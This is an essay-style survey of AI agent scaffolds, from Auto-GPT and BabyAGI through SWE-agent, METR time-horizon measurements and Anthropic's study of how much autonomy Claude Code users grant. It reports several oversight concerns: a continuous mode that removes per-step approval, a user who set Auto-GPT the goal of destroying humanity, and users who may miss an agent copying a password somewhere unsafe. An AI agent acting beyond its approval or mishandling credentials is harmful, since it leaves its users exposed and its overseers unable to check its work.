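Two people outside the large AI companies built such loops within days of each other. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small company in Edinburgh that applied video game techniques in other fields, uploaded a program called Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. In Seattle, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima had noticed people asking ChatGPT to act as a start-up co-founder, and he tried to automate the whole exchange. He showed a prototype on Twitter in late March, and a friend named it BabyAGI. Nakajima described himself as primarily an investor, not a software developer, in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023).

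Both programs sent prompts to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and neither involved any training. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an article in the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space, reports that the original BabyAGI had under 150 lines of code and was publicly released on 2 April.

BabyAGI's user sets an objective and a first task. The program then repeats a cycle:

1. It takes the first task from its list and asks the model to complete it, given the objective and the results of related earlier tasks.
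2. It stores the answer in a database that can find past results by similarity of meaning.
3. It asks the model what new tasks follow from the answer.
4. It asks the model to put the whole list in order of priority.

Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes separate agents for executing, creating and prioritising tasks, but each is just a different prompt to a language model. Kahn reported that Nakajima's first version of BabyAGI didn't act on the model's responses, even when "executing" a task. Given the task of emailing ten customers, it could have written the email but not sent it. It had memory and persistence but almost no means of acting on the world, which made it a planner in a loop rather than an agent. Other developers soon connected it to the internet.

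Auto-GPT had about 7,300 lines of code, and from the start it could copy software projects, start other agents, post tweets and generate images. In his demonstration, Richards gave it the goal of developing and running businesses to increase the user's net worth. By default, the user had to approve each step by typing "yes". But the user could change a setting to put it in "continuous" mode, where it ran without approval, either for a set number of steps or indefinitely.

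Within about two weeks, Auto-GPT was the top trending project on GitHub. Users tried both programs on market research, sales prospecting, podcast preparation and debugging, and one person gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity.

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, was alarmed by how easy it had been to build such an agent. He noted in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) that BabyAGI had taken about three days to build and that GPT-4 had written all its code. He thought the loop added several features of human thinking that a bare language model lacks, such as checking progress against a goal and remembering what one has already tried. He therefore thought loops would very likely greatly increase a model's effective intelligence, and he expected an internet full of bots built this way within a year.

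Latent Space was more cautious about timing, comparing the agents of 2023 to self-driving cars in about 2015 and expecting people to hand over control gradually during the following decade. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn he could easily imagine scenarios in which such agents would be hard to control, but he thought the most immediate danger was an unexpectedly large bill from OpenAI.

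Some commentators welcomed agents like Auto-GPT. They argued that if people were eventually going to turn models into agents, it was better to start with weak ones, so that society could learn from small accidents before the models became dangerous. Others replied that the first group was assuming nobody would refrain from building agents, and that the main evidence for this assumption was Auto-GPT itself.

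The programs accomplished very little at first. Early users complained that the programs wandered off task, left work half finished or got stuck. Favourable reports mostly concerned research summaries that GPT-4 could produce anyway, with somewhat less prodding from the user. Belcic and Stryker describe BabyAGI as more of an educational sandbox than something a business could rely on.

Herd later reviewed *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* and admitted that progress had been "a bit slower than I expected". He gave two main reasons. People rarely write down every step of their reasoning, so models trained on their text were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had assumed, and developers had to train them for it specifically. Agents were also surprisingly bad at reading web pages from their underlying code, and improved once models could look at the page as an image. He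 added that companies had put more effort into improving models than agents. This suggests that building the loop was easier than improving the models inside it, and that the loop became useful once those models improved, partly through training on tasks with many steps.

### Why the early loops failed

A model that chooses the next action by continuing a text can easily get stuck. If the history shows the same failed search three times in a row, a fourth attempt is a natural continuation. A programmer can have the scaffold stop the loop when it detects repeated actions, but this only saves money and doesn't help the model choose a better action.

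BabyAGI could also keep running indefinitely without repeating itself. Each cycle removes one task from the list and adds any new ones the model generates. If the model generates *m* new tasks each time, a list that starts with one task contains 1 + *n*(*m* − 1) tasks after *n* cycles. With three new tasks per cycle, the list contains 41 tasks after 20 cycles. The list gets shorter only if the model usually generates no new tasks, and a model prompted for new tasks tends to generate some.

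Another difficulty was that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run eventually fills it. The scaffold then has to leave something out. If it drops the oldest messages, the model may no longer have a result it needs, or even any record of having tried an approach. Storing results in a database, as BabyAGI does, helps only when the search finds the right entry.

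Keeping the full history can also hurt performance. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 300 software repair tasks. Its agent solved 18% of the tasks when the scaffold kept only the last five results in full and shortened earlier ones to a line each, but 15% with the full history. Showing the agent whole files instead of 100 lines at a time reduced its score to 12.7%.

The most general problem is that an agent becomes less likely to finish a task as the number of steps grows. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

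| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Longest task completed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

A step that works 95% of the time seems reliable in a chat window, where a person reads each answer and fixes the bad ones. Without that person's corrections, the same model fails more than half of 20-step tasks. The last column also shows why agents can seem to improve suddenly. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% improves each answer only slightly, but it lets the agent handle tasks about five times as long.

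The formula is too pessimistic when agents can correct their mistakes. If an agent makes an error at 5% of steps but notices and repairs 80% of them, only 1% of steps leave an error behind, so it does as well as an agent that gets 99% of steps right. This depends on whether the scaffold returns something that reveals the mistake. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that repairs succeeded when the scaffold gave a usable signal, such as a failed test, but that agents often missed errors when they checked their work against their own criteria. This may be one reason why agents improved early at programming, where a test can expose a mistake in seconds.

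The formula can also overestimate how much retries help, because errors are not independent. An agent that misunderstands a bug report is likely to misunderstand it again on the next pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three recent models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks and found that the task explained 32% of the variation in success, far more than the model or scaffold did. This suggests that failures came more from particular tasks being too hard than from random slips. The typical failed run also produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one, because the models kept producing actions when the loop prompted them instead of giving up.

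### What a scaffold is worth

Researchers can measure what a scaffold adds by keeping the model fixed and changing only the software around it. Yang and colleagues did this with SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 software projects. Each problem has tests that a correct fix must pass. Without a loop, a search program picked the most relevant files and the model wrote a fix in a single attempt. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model released in late 2023, solved 1.31% of the problems this way. The same model solved 12.47% with SWE-agent, a loop with commands designed for searching, viewing and editing code.

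On a smaller set of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% in a single attempt, 11% in a loop that let it run ordinary computer commands, and 18% with SWE-agent. More than half of the improvement came from letting the model act and see the result, and the rest came from giving it commands that suited it better. SWE-agent cost $1.67 per solved problem, against $0.13 for a single attempt, but that is still very little compared with a programmer's wages.

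Adding a command could lower the score. The agent scored 15.7% with no special search tool and 12% with one that showed results one at a time, like the search tools people use. The score fell because the agent went through every result in turn until it ran out of budget or context.

The gain didn't always require an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, reports that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 23.2% with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless. Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of stages for locating and repairing a fault, and the model never chooses what to do next. For a model of that generation, a programmer's fixed plan could work better than the model's own. So a developer could have kept much of the benefit of wrapping software around a model without giving the model autonomy.

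As models improved, elaborate scaffolds became less valuable for programming. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared them with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal loop. Between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 percentage points to 4.1 for SWE-agent and from 13.6 to 5.5 for OpenHands, both full-featured scaffolds. The advantage didn't shrink steadily in every family of models, and the paper suggests that some models are too weak to use a complex scaffold while others are strong enough not to need one. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success but greatly affected cost. For example, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

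These small differences show that a strong model with a basic loop and access to a computer no longer needs much help from specialised commands. That makes it easier to turn a model into an agent, since the simplest scaffolds now do most of what the elaborate ones do. The differences don't show that the loop itself has stopped mattering, because every scaffold in those comparisons has one.

Memory is still a large exception. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out by trying things. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest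 moves when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction (summarising older material), the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later found a similar effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results for OpenAI's newest flagship model on two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning and compact long histories. The best score was 62.7% on the standard scaffold and 99.9% on OpenAI's. The two scores used different reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts, but the gap is large at every setting.

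| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Better memory raised scores more than any amount of extra reasoning did, and it also lowered the cost. But both versions are agent loops, so the gap of about 36 points at the maximum setting measures the value of better memory, not of the loop itself. Memory also helps unusually much in these games, because a player has to discover the rules early and use them later. The gap would be smaller on a task that fits easily into one context window.

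ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers such settings fair in a test if every customer can use them and their developers didn't build them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to scaffolds that contain knowledge of the test.

A model may also perform better in one company's scaffold than in another's. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests models on long office tasks in several languages, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92% of tasks in Anthropic's own scaffold and 70% in OpenAI's, while the results of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, hardly changed between scaffolds. A test in a single scaffold can therefore seriously underestimate what a model could do as an agent. This matters when a developer checks that a model is harmless before release, because customers may later run it in a better scaffold than the one tested.

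Models may eventually do some of what scaffolds do now. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to reproduce, without a scaffold, what a smaller model achieved with one. On bracket-matching problems and a box-pushing puzzle game, sufficiently large models matched and then outperformed the scaffolded one. These were small experiments, and training can't replace the parts of a scaffold that let a model act, since something outside the model must still carry out its actions.

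### Who can add the loop

Karnofsky was right that connecting Google Maps to a car isn't easy, because somebody has to build the machinery that turns directions on a screen into movements of the steering wheel. For a language model, most of the equivalent machinery already exists. Computers have accepted typed commands for decades. When a model tells a person which command to type, it has already written the command, so the only missing part is a program that passes it to the computer.

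People were tempted to build agents in 2023, although Karnofsky had also doubted that anyone sensible would be. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 as a service that returned text, and an investor with little programming experience turned it into a rough agent in a few days. Anyone could copy his program or Auto-GPT for free and pay only OpenAI's charge for each request. Kahn pointed out that the start-ups Adept and Inflection had by then raised $415 million and $225 million to build commercial assistants that did similar things. Most people never tried to build an agent, but their restraint has little effect, because one person who publishes a working loop makes it available to everyone else.

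Outsiders can also add more than a basic loop. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the context management that helped GPT-6 Astra relies on documented features that any paying developer can use. The same article reports that Nvidia, which had no control over the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, built a scaffold that took the model from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level. Nvidia may have tuned its software to these games, so the result may not carry over to other work.

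A developer that runs a model on its own servers has some control over its use, because it can watch for automated use, refuse certain requests or close accounts. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, because users can then run the model on their own machines. *Mingbird* (2026) is a scaffold for small open models that run on an ordinary Windows computer, including some with only 2 billion or 4 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the largest models.

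A loop can't make every system into a capable agent. A route planner in a loop can still only propose routes, and the disappointing results of 2023 show that even a general model may choose its actions too badly to be useful. Whoever adds the loop also has to supply the affordances, and can give an agent access to a bank account or a company's servers only if they already have it. But these limits depend on how capable the model is and what its user has access to, not on whether its developer called it a tool. Once a model is good enough at choosing the next step, customers can make an agent out of it even if its developer sells it only as an adviser.

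## Whether systems that act also learn and reason better

Running a model in a loop produces a useful agent only if the model chooses its steps well. Gwern argues in the second half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system also learns to choose well by acting. A system that decides what to compute, which data to look for and which experiments to run should give better answers than one that learns from whatever data it receives. If so, a developer who only wants an excellent adviser still has a reason to build an agent.

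Gwern finds useful choices to be made at every level of a neural network. While answering a question, the network can focus on the relevant parts of the input, or spend longer on hard questions than easy ones. Training can concentrate on the examples the network gets wrong. Another program can search for a better network design. A system in contact with the outside world can also run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one.

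Most of these choices don't create an agent in the sense that matters for tool AI. A route planner that concentrates on the busiest roads still only draws a route. The system affects something outside itself only in the last case, so much of Gwern's evidence concerns systems that Karnofsky would have called tools.

### Choosing what to learn from

Active learning, in which a system picks the examples it learns from, shows how large the gain can be. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a chemical starts to kill cells, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test shows only whether the cells died at one dose.

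If the laboratory tests *n* random doses, the nearest ones on either side of the threshold will typically be about 1/*n* away from it, so locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 tests. But the laboratory could test 0.5 first, then 0.75 if the cells survived or 0.25 if they died, and so on. Each test halves the range that contains the threshold, so ten tests shrink it to 1/1,024. In general, reaching an error of *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε* random examples but only log(1/*ε*) chosen ones. An error of one in a million takes about a million random tests or 20 chosen ones.

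Gwern takes this result from a 2010 survey and calls it a toy problem. The result still holds with some noise. If 10% of tests gave the wrong answer, the laboratory could run each one seven times and use the majority answer, which would take 70 tests and go wrong about 3% of the time. The result depends more on there being a single threshold. If the chemical killed cells only within a band of doses 0.001 wide, a test outside the band would rule out very little, and the laboratory would need hundreds of tests however it chose them.

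A tool can also do active learning. A program could print the next dose to test and leave a technician to approve and run the test, ten times in all. Autonomy becomes valuable when a system needs millions of answers, or when each answer takes a fraction of a second but the technician takes a minute.

### From imitation to self-play

Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. Its developers first trained it to predict the next move in records of human games. It then played against versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. Gwern credits self-play with taking the program from professional to superhuman level.

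Self-play trained the program to win rather than to match human moves. It also gave the program practice in positions missing from records of human games. Good players avoid terrible moves, so a model trained only on their games has no examples of what follows such a move and may respond badly when an opponent plays one.

Random data contains too few successes to teach a system a task that takes several correct steps. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object. If a grip takes five correct movements in a row, with ten options for each, a random sequence succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts. A robot that could tell after each movement whether it had chosen correctly would need at most 50 tries.

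Go suits this method unusually well. A computer can simulate the game exactly, every game has a clear result, and losing does no harm. The self-play took place in training. During the match with Lee, a member of DeepMind's team placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and Go players now use similar programs to study their own games. AlphaGo is good evidence that acting in training can produce a better system, but it doesn't show that the finished system has to act.

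Another of Gwern's examples is YouTube's recommendation software, which learns from its effects on real people. It originally predicted which video a user would watch next. Engineers then switched it to reinforcement learning, which accounts for how a recommendation affects what the user watches later. One of them called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". YouTube got this improvement by moving away from a pure predictor, which gets no reward for changing its users and is appealing as a safe design partly for that reason.

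### The superset argument

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can decline to do anything except answer questions, and it is then a tool. Where acting doesn't help, it does as well as the tool, and where acting helps, it can do better. In symbols, let *T* be the set of policies open to a tool, *A* the larger set open to an agent and *V*(*π*) the value of following policy *π*. Because *A* contains everything in *T*,

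max over *π* in *A* of *V*(*π*) ≥ max over *π* in *T* of *V*(*π*)

This is true of the best possible policies, but training has to find a good policy from limited experience, and a larger set contains more bad policies to pick by mistake. Suppose giving advice is worth 10 points per case, and the system could instead take any of ten actions, each worth 8 on average. It tries each action once, and the results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. About 95% of the time, at least one action will look better than advice, so the system will usually act when it should give advice.

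After 100 tries of each action, luck shifts each action's average by about 0.3 points, and the agent will almost always learn to stick to advice. But it gives up 2,000 points over those 1,000 tries and ends up only as good as the tool was at the start. If one of the ten actions had been worth 11 points, the agent would have given up 1,700 points during the tries and needed another 1,700 cases to make them up.

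Gwern says this example assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon for later gains to outweigh the losses from exploring. A shop with a million similar cases a year easily meets both conditions, but a hospital with a few hundred patients may not, and some of its trial actions would do permanent harm. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to train and can take much more computing power, though he expects their advantage to grow as hardware and datasets improve.

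The proof is compatible with tools and agents being equally intelligent, as Gwern acknowledges. It also leaves out the tool's user, who can act on the tool's advice and report back, so user and tool together have most of the agent's options. The agent's main advantage is speed, which lets it run more experiments.

### The case for prediction

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, but he disagrees with Gwern about where their intelligence comes from. He described a model like GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a text predictor that took 99.9% of the computing power, plus a light adapter that turns it into a chatbot. A trading agent built on GPT-4 would also get its intelligence from the text predictor. On this view, developers get most of a model's ability by training it to predict a fixed body of data, and add agency afterwards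 with little extra computing power.

Barak assumes that ability depends mainly on how much computation goes into training. If so, prediction has a large advantage, because it corrects the model at every word. A 10,000-word record of someone repairing a program gives the model 10,000 corrections. If the model instead writes a 10,000-word attempt and learns only whether it passed, it gets one piece of feedback, and someone has to pay to produce the attempt.

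He also pointed out that a model can't take 3.6 trillion training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. At one second per action, a single copy would need about 114,000 years. A million copies running in parallel would need only six weeks, so the delay doesn't make such training impossible in a simulation. The delay is a much more serious problem when each action is a laboratory experiment or a conversation with a customer.

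This also limits what we can conclude from active learning. In the dose example, ten chosen tests are as useful as 1,000 random ones, but the random tests cost less in total if each costs less than a hundredth as much as a chosen one. Text that people have already written costs very little per word, so learning from it may cost less even if it takes far more data.

The language models of 2023 seemed to support Barak, since GPT-4 could write code, translate and answer questions in most fields after training that consisted mostly of prediction. That year, users of the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum graded Karnofsky's 2012 prediction. One gave him credit for partly foreseeing such models but thought Gwern was winning in the end, because developers were turning them into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems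 had become useful for far more things than supporters of tool AI expected, yet were hardly agentic. This commenter had assumed that so much general ability would require agency. A third still expected agents to arrive, and promised to admit being very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete in five years.

Gwern denies that language models lack agency. He argues that because people make plans and pursue goals, a model that learns to predict their writing also learns to imitate agents. He regards this as a kind of reinforcement learning from a fixed record. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he says that the danger of a tool planning like an agent seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could imitate one. He also notes that researchers have used language models to control robots without retraining them.

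This reply explains why a simple loop could turn GPT-4 into an agent of sorts, and it weakens the hope that a text predictor would be free of agent-like behaviour. But it also supports much of Barak's position, because if a model can pick up agency by predicting text, it doesn't need to act to become intelligent, or even to become an agent.

### Training on whole tasks

Imitation proved a poor way to learn long tasks. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, explains why with an experiment Stephane Ross ran around 2009 as a graduate student. Ross recorded himself playing the racing game SuperTuxKart and trained a neural network to press the buttons he would press. The network drove well for a few seconds and then drifted off the track. Ross had stayed near the middle of the road, so his recordings showed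 almost nothing about how to get back there. A small mistake took the network somewhere unfamiliar, where it was more likely to make another.

Ross and his supervisor, Drew Bagnell, showed that such errors compound. If a network has a probability *ε* of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers, the expected number of bad steps in a run of *T* steps is roughly *εT*²/2 when *εT* is small. With a 1% error rate, a 10-step run contains about half a bad step on average, and a 100-step run contains about 37. If the network always recovered immediately, the 100-step run would contain one bad step on average.

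Ross solved the problem by letting the network drive while he pressed the buttons he would have pressed in its place. He retrained it after each lap, and within a few laps it stayed on the track. This supports Gwern's argument in a simple setting, because the most useful examples were ones that only the network's own driving could produce.

Understanding AI suggests that Auto-GPT and BabyAGI likewise failed in 2023 because GPT-4's small early mistakes led to more mistakes. A language model can go wrong in too many ways for people to correct it as Ross corrected his network, so companies needed automatic feedback. They already used reinforcement learning with automatic ratings to make chatbots polite and helpful. During 2024, they shifted a growing share of their training budgets to the stages after text prediction, including reinforcement learning on reasoning and on multi-step tasks.

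OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. A model trained only by imitation would probably have gone wrong over that length. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described training it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The model's reasoning grew longer during training without anyone telling it to write more. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had only learned to predict text, and reported that its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

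A comparison by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities supports Gwern's view more directly. They trained the same model on new problems by either imitation or reinforcement learning. According to Understanding AI, imitation usually worked faster on problems like those in the training data. On less familiar problems, the model trained by imitation got worse with more training, while the one trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as on familiar ones.

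But reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. If a pretrained model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it has about a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, that chance is less than 0.01%, so there is almost never a success to reinforce. Prediction therefore determines which problems reinforcement learning can start on. Waymo, the self-driving car company, found that combining prediction with reinforcement learning produced better driving than either alone.

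Barak was right that prediction comes first, though the adapter has become a much larger part of training than he described. A person can still use a model like o1 purely as a tool by asking it a question and reading the answer. But a company that wants the best adviser now has a reason to train it on long tasks with tools. The resulting model can already act, so only the software around it limits it to advising.

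### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first estimate how long human experts take on each task and then fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. One way to write the curve is

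*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the model completes 80% of tasks that are a quarter as long as *h*.

The first five figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last from METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
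|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 (full version) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years, which means it doubled about every five months.

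The latest figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving few that could show its limits. METR (2026) had enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

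The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those human times could still make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

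Doubling the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the gap between GPT-4 and o1 lies in the 2 to 30 minute range, so the tenfold jump exaggerates how much better o1 was. The later growth, from 40 minutes to 12 hours or more, is harder to attribute to this effect.

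METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Companies' internal records show much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) puts the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, at about 9 minutes for research tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools. It puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at 4 hours.

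Part of the gap comes from differences in the people used for comparison. A specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses, which alone would turn 4 hours into 24 minutes. But OpenAI's agents in October were newer than Mythos, so they should have done better than 24 minutes if METR's trend carried over fully to research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely with the type of work. Across tasks of all lengths, agents succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

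### What caused the gains

The timing fits an explanation based on reinforcement learning. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The article forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of computing costs. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold by raising the whole budget 9%, but if it already spends half, the same increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large.

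However, over the same period companies also improved pretraining (the text-prediction stage) and the scaffolds in which METR tests the models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This AI-assisted research could have improved prediction, reinforcement learning or both, so the rising trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

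Differences between kinds of task are more informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is a METR update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

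This is roughly what one would expect if reinforcement learning had driven the gains, because it works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Text prediction doesn't need checkable answers, and its training text includes plenty of philosophy. But an agent can also find its mistakes as it works on checkable tasks, so agents would have an advantage on these tasks even if training had treated every subject equally.

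*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested the model without letting it write out its reasoning and put its 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks from METR's. The researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. Longer reasoning therefore can't account for all the progress. The rest may not come from training on prediction, though, because reinforcement learning changes the same weights that the model uses when it answers immediately. Separating the effects of prediction and reinforcement learning would take pairs of large models with equal training budgets, one trained only to predict and the other trained partly by acting, with both tested as advisers.

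## How much autonomy users give agents in practice

Time horizons come from tests, where nobody steps in and mistakes do no real damage, so they don't measure how much people let agents do at work. Users decide that, and they can make a very capable agent ask permission for every command or let a weak one run all night.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that run the models, because they hold the records. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which uses two sets of records. The first comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and changes files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In these records, the researchers could follow whole sessions and see when users approved actions or interrupted. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' software that uses Claude. A tool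 call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. The sample covers many kinds of work, but the researchers couldn't link the calls into sessions, so they don't know what each agent did next.

To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the records instead of its staff. Claude assessed how complex each task was, whether a person took part and how much harm a mistake could cause. Staff checked a set of these classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also be too low, because customers may review an agent's work later in systems Anthropic can't see.

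### Longer runs

A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The rise was gradual, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't fully explain this, and that users were probably also learning to trust the agent and giving it bigger tasks. It concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. For comparison, it cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that this figure measures how long tasks take a person, not Claude. An agent seven times as fast as a person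 would do five hours of human work in about 43 minutes, so the comparison doesn't establish that users gave models less autonomy than they could handle.

Records from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the models also improved during those months.

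The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* reports that the longest turns got longer again when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. If so, new models may affect turn length more than one would infer from the smooth rise in the autumn.

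An agent can run for a long time while making few decisions. Jellyfish sells software for tracking programmers' work, and its *AI Agent Autonomy* covers its customers' use of Claude Code in spring 2026. The median session lasted about a minute, and one in a thousand lasted more than 94 minutes. These times include waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated process to finish, and another just checked on something every ten minutes.

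### Approving less and interrupting more

At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for approval before every command and file change unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

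Anthropic thinks the rise in automatic approval mostly reflects a change in how people oversee agents, though it may seem that they stop checking once they're used to the agent. Users have little need to interrupt when they approve each action, but once they let the agent run, they have to watch it and step in when it goes wrong.

The interruptions show that some experienced users are watching, but not how many. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, so if each turn has a 9% chance of an interruption, about 31% of sessions contain at least one. In the other 69%, the user may have watched closely and found nothing wrong, or may not have been watching.

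Users most often interrupted Claude to correct it or supply technical information it lacked, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when users had enough help to continue by themselves. People mostly seem to be watching for work that is going badly, which is different from watching for harm. A programmer will quickly notice that an agent is editing the wrong file, but may not notice that it has copied a password somewhere unsafe.

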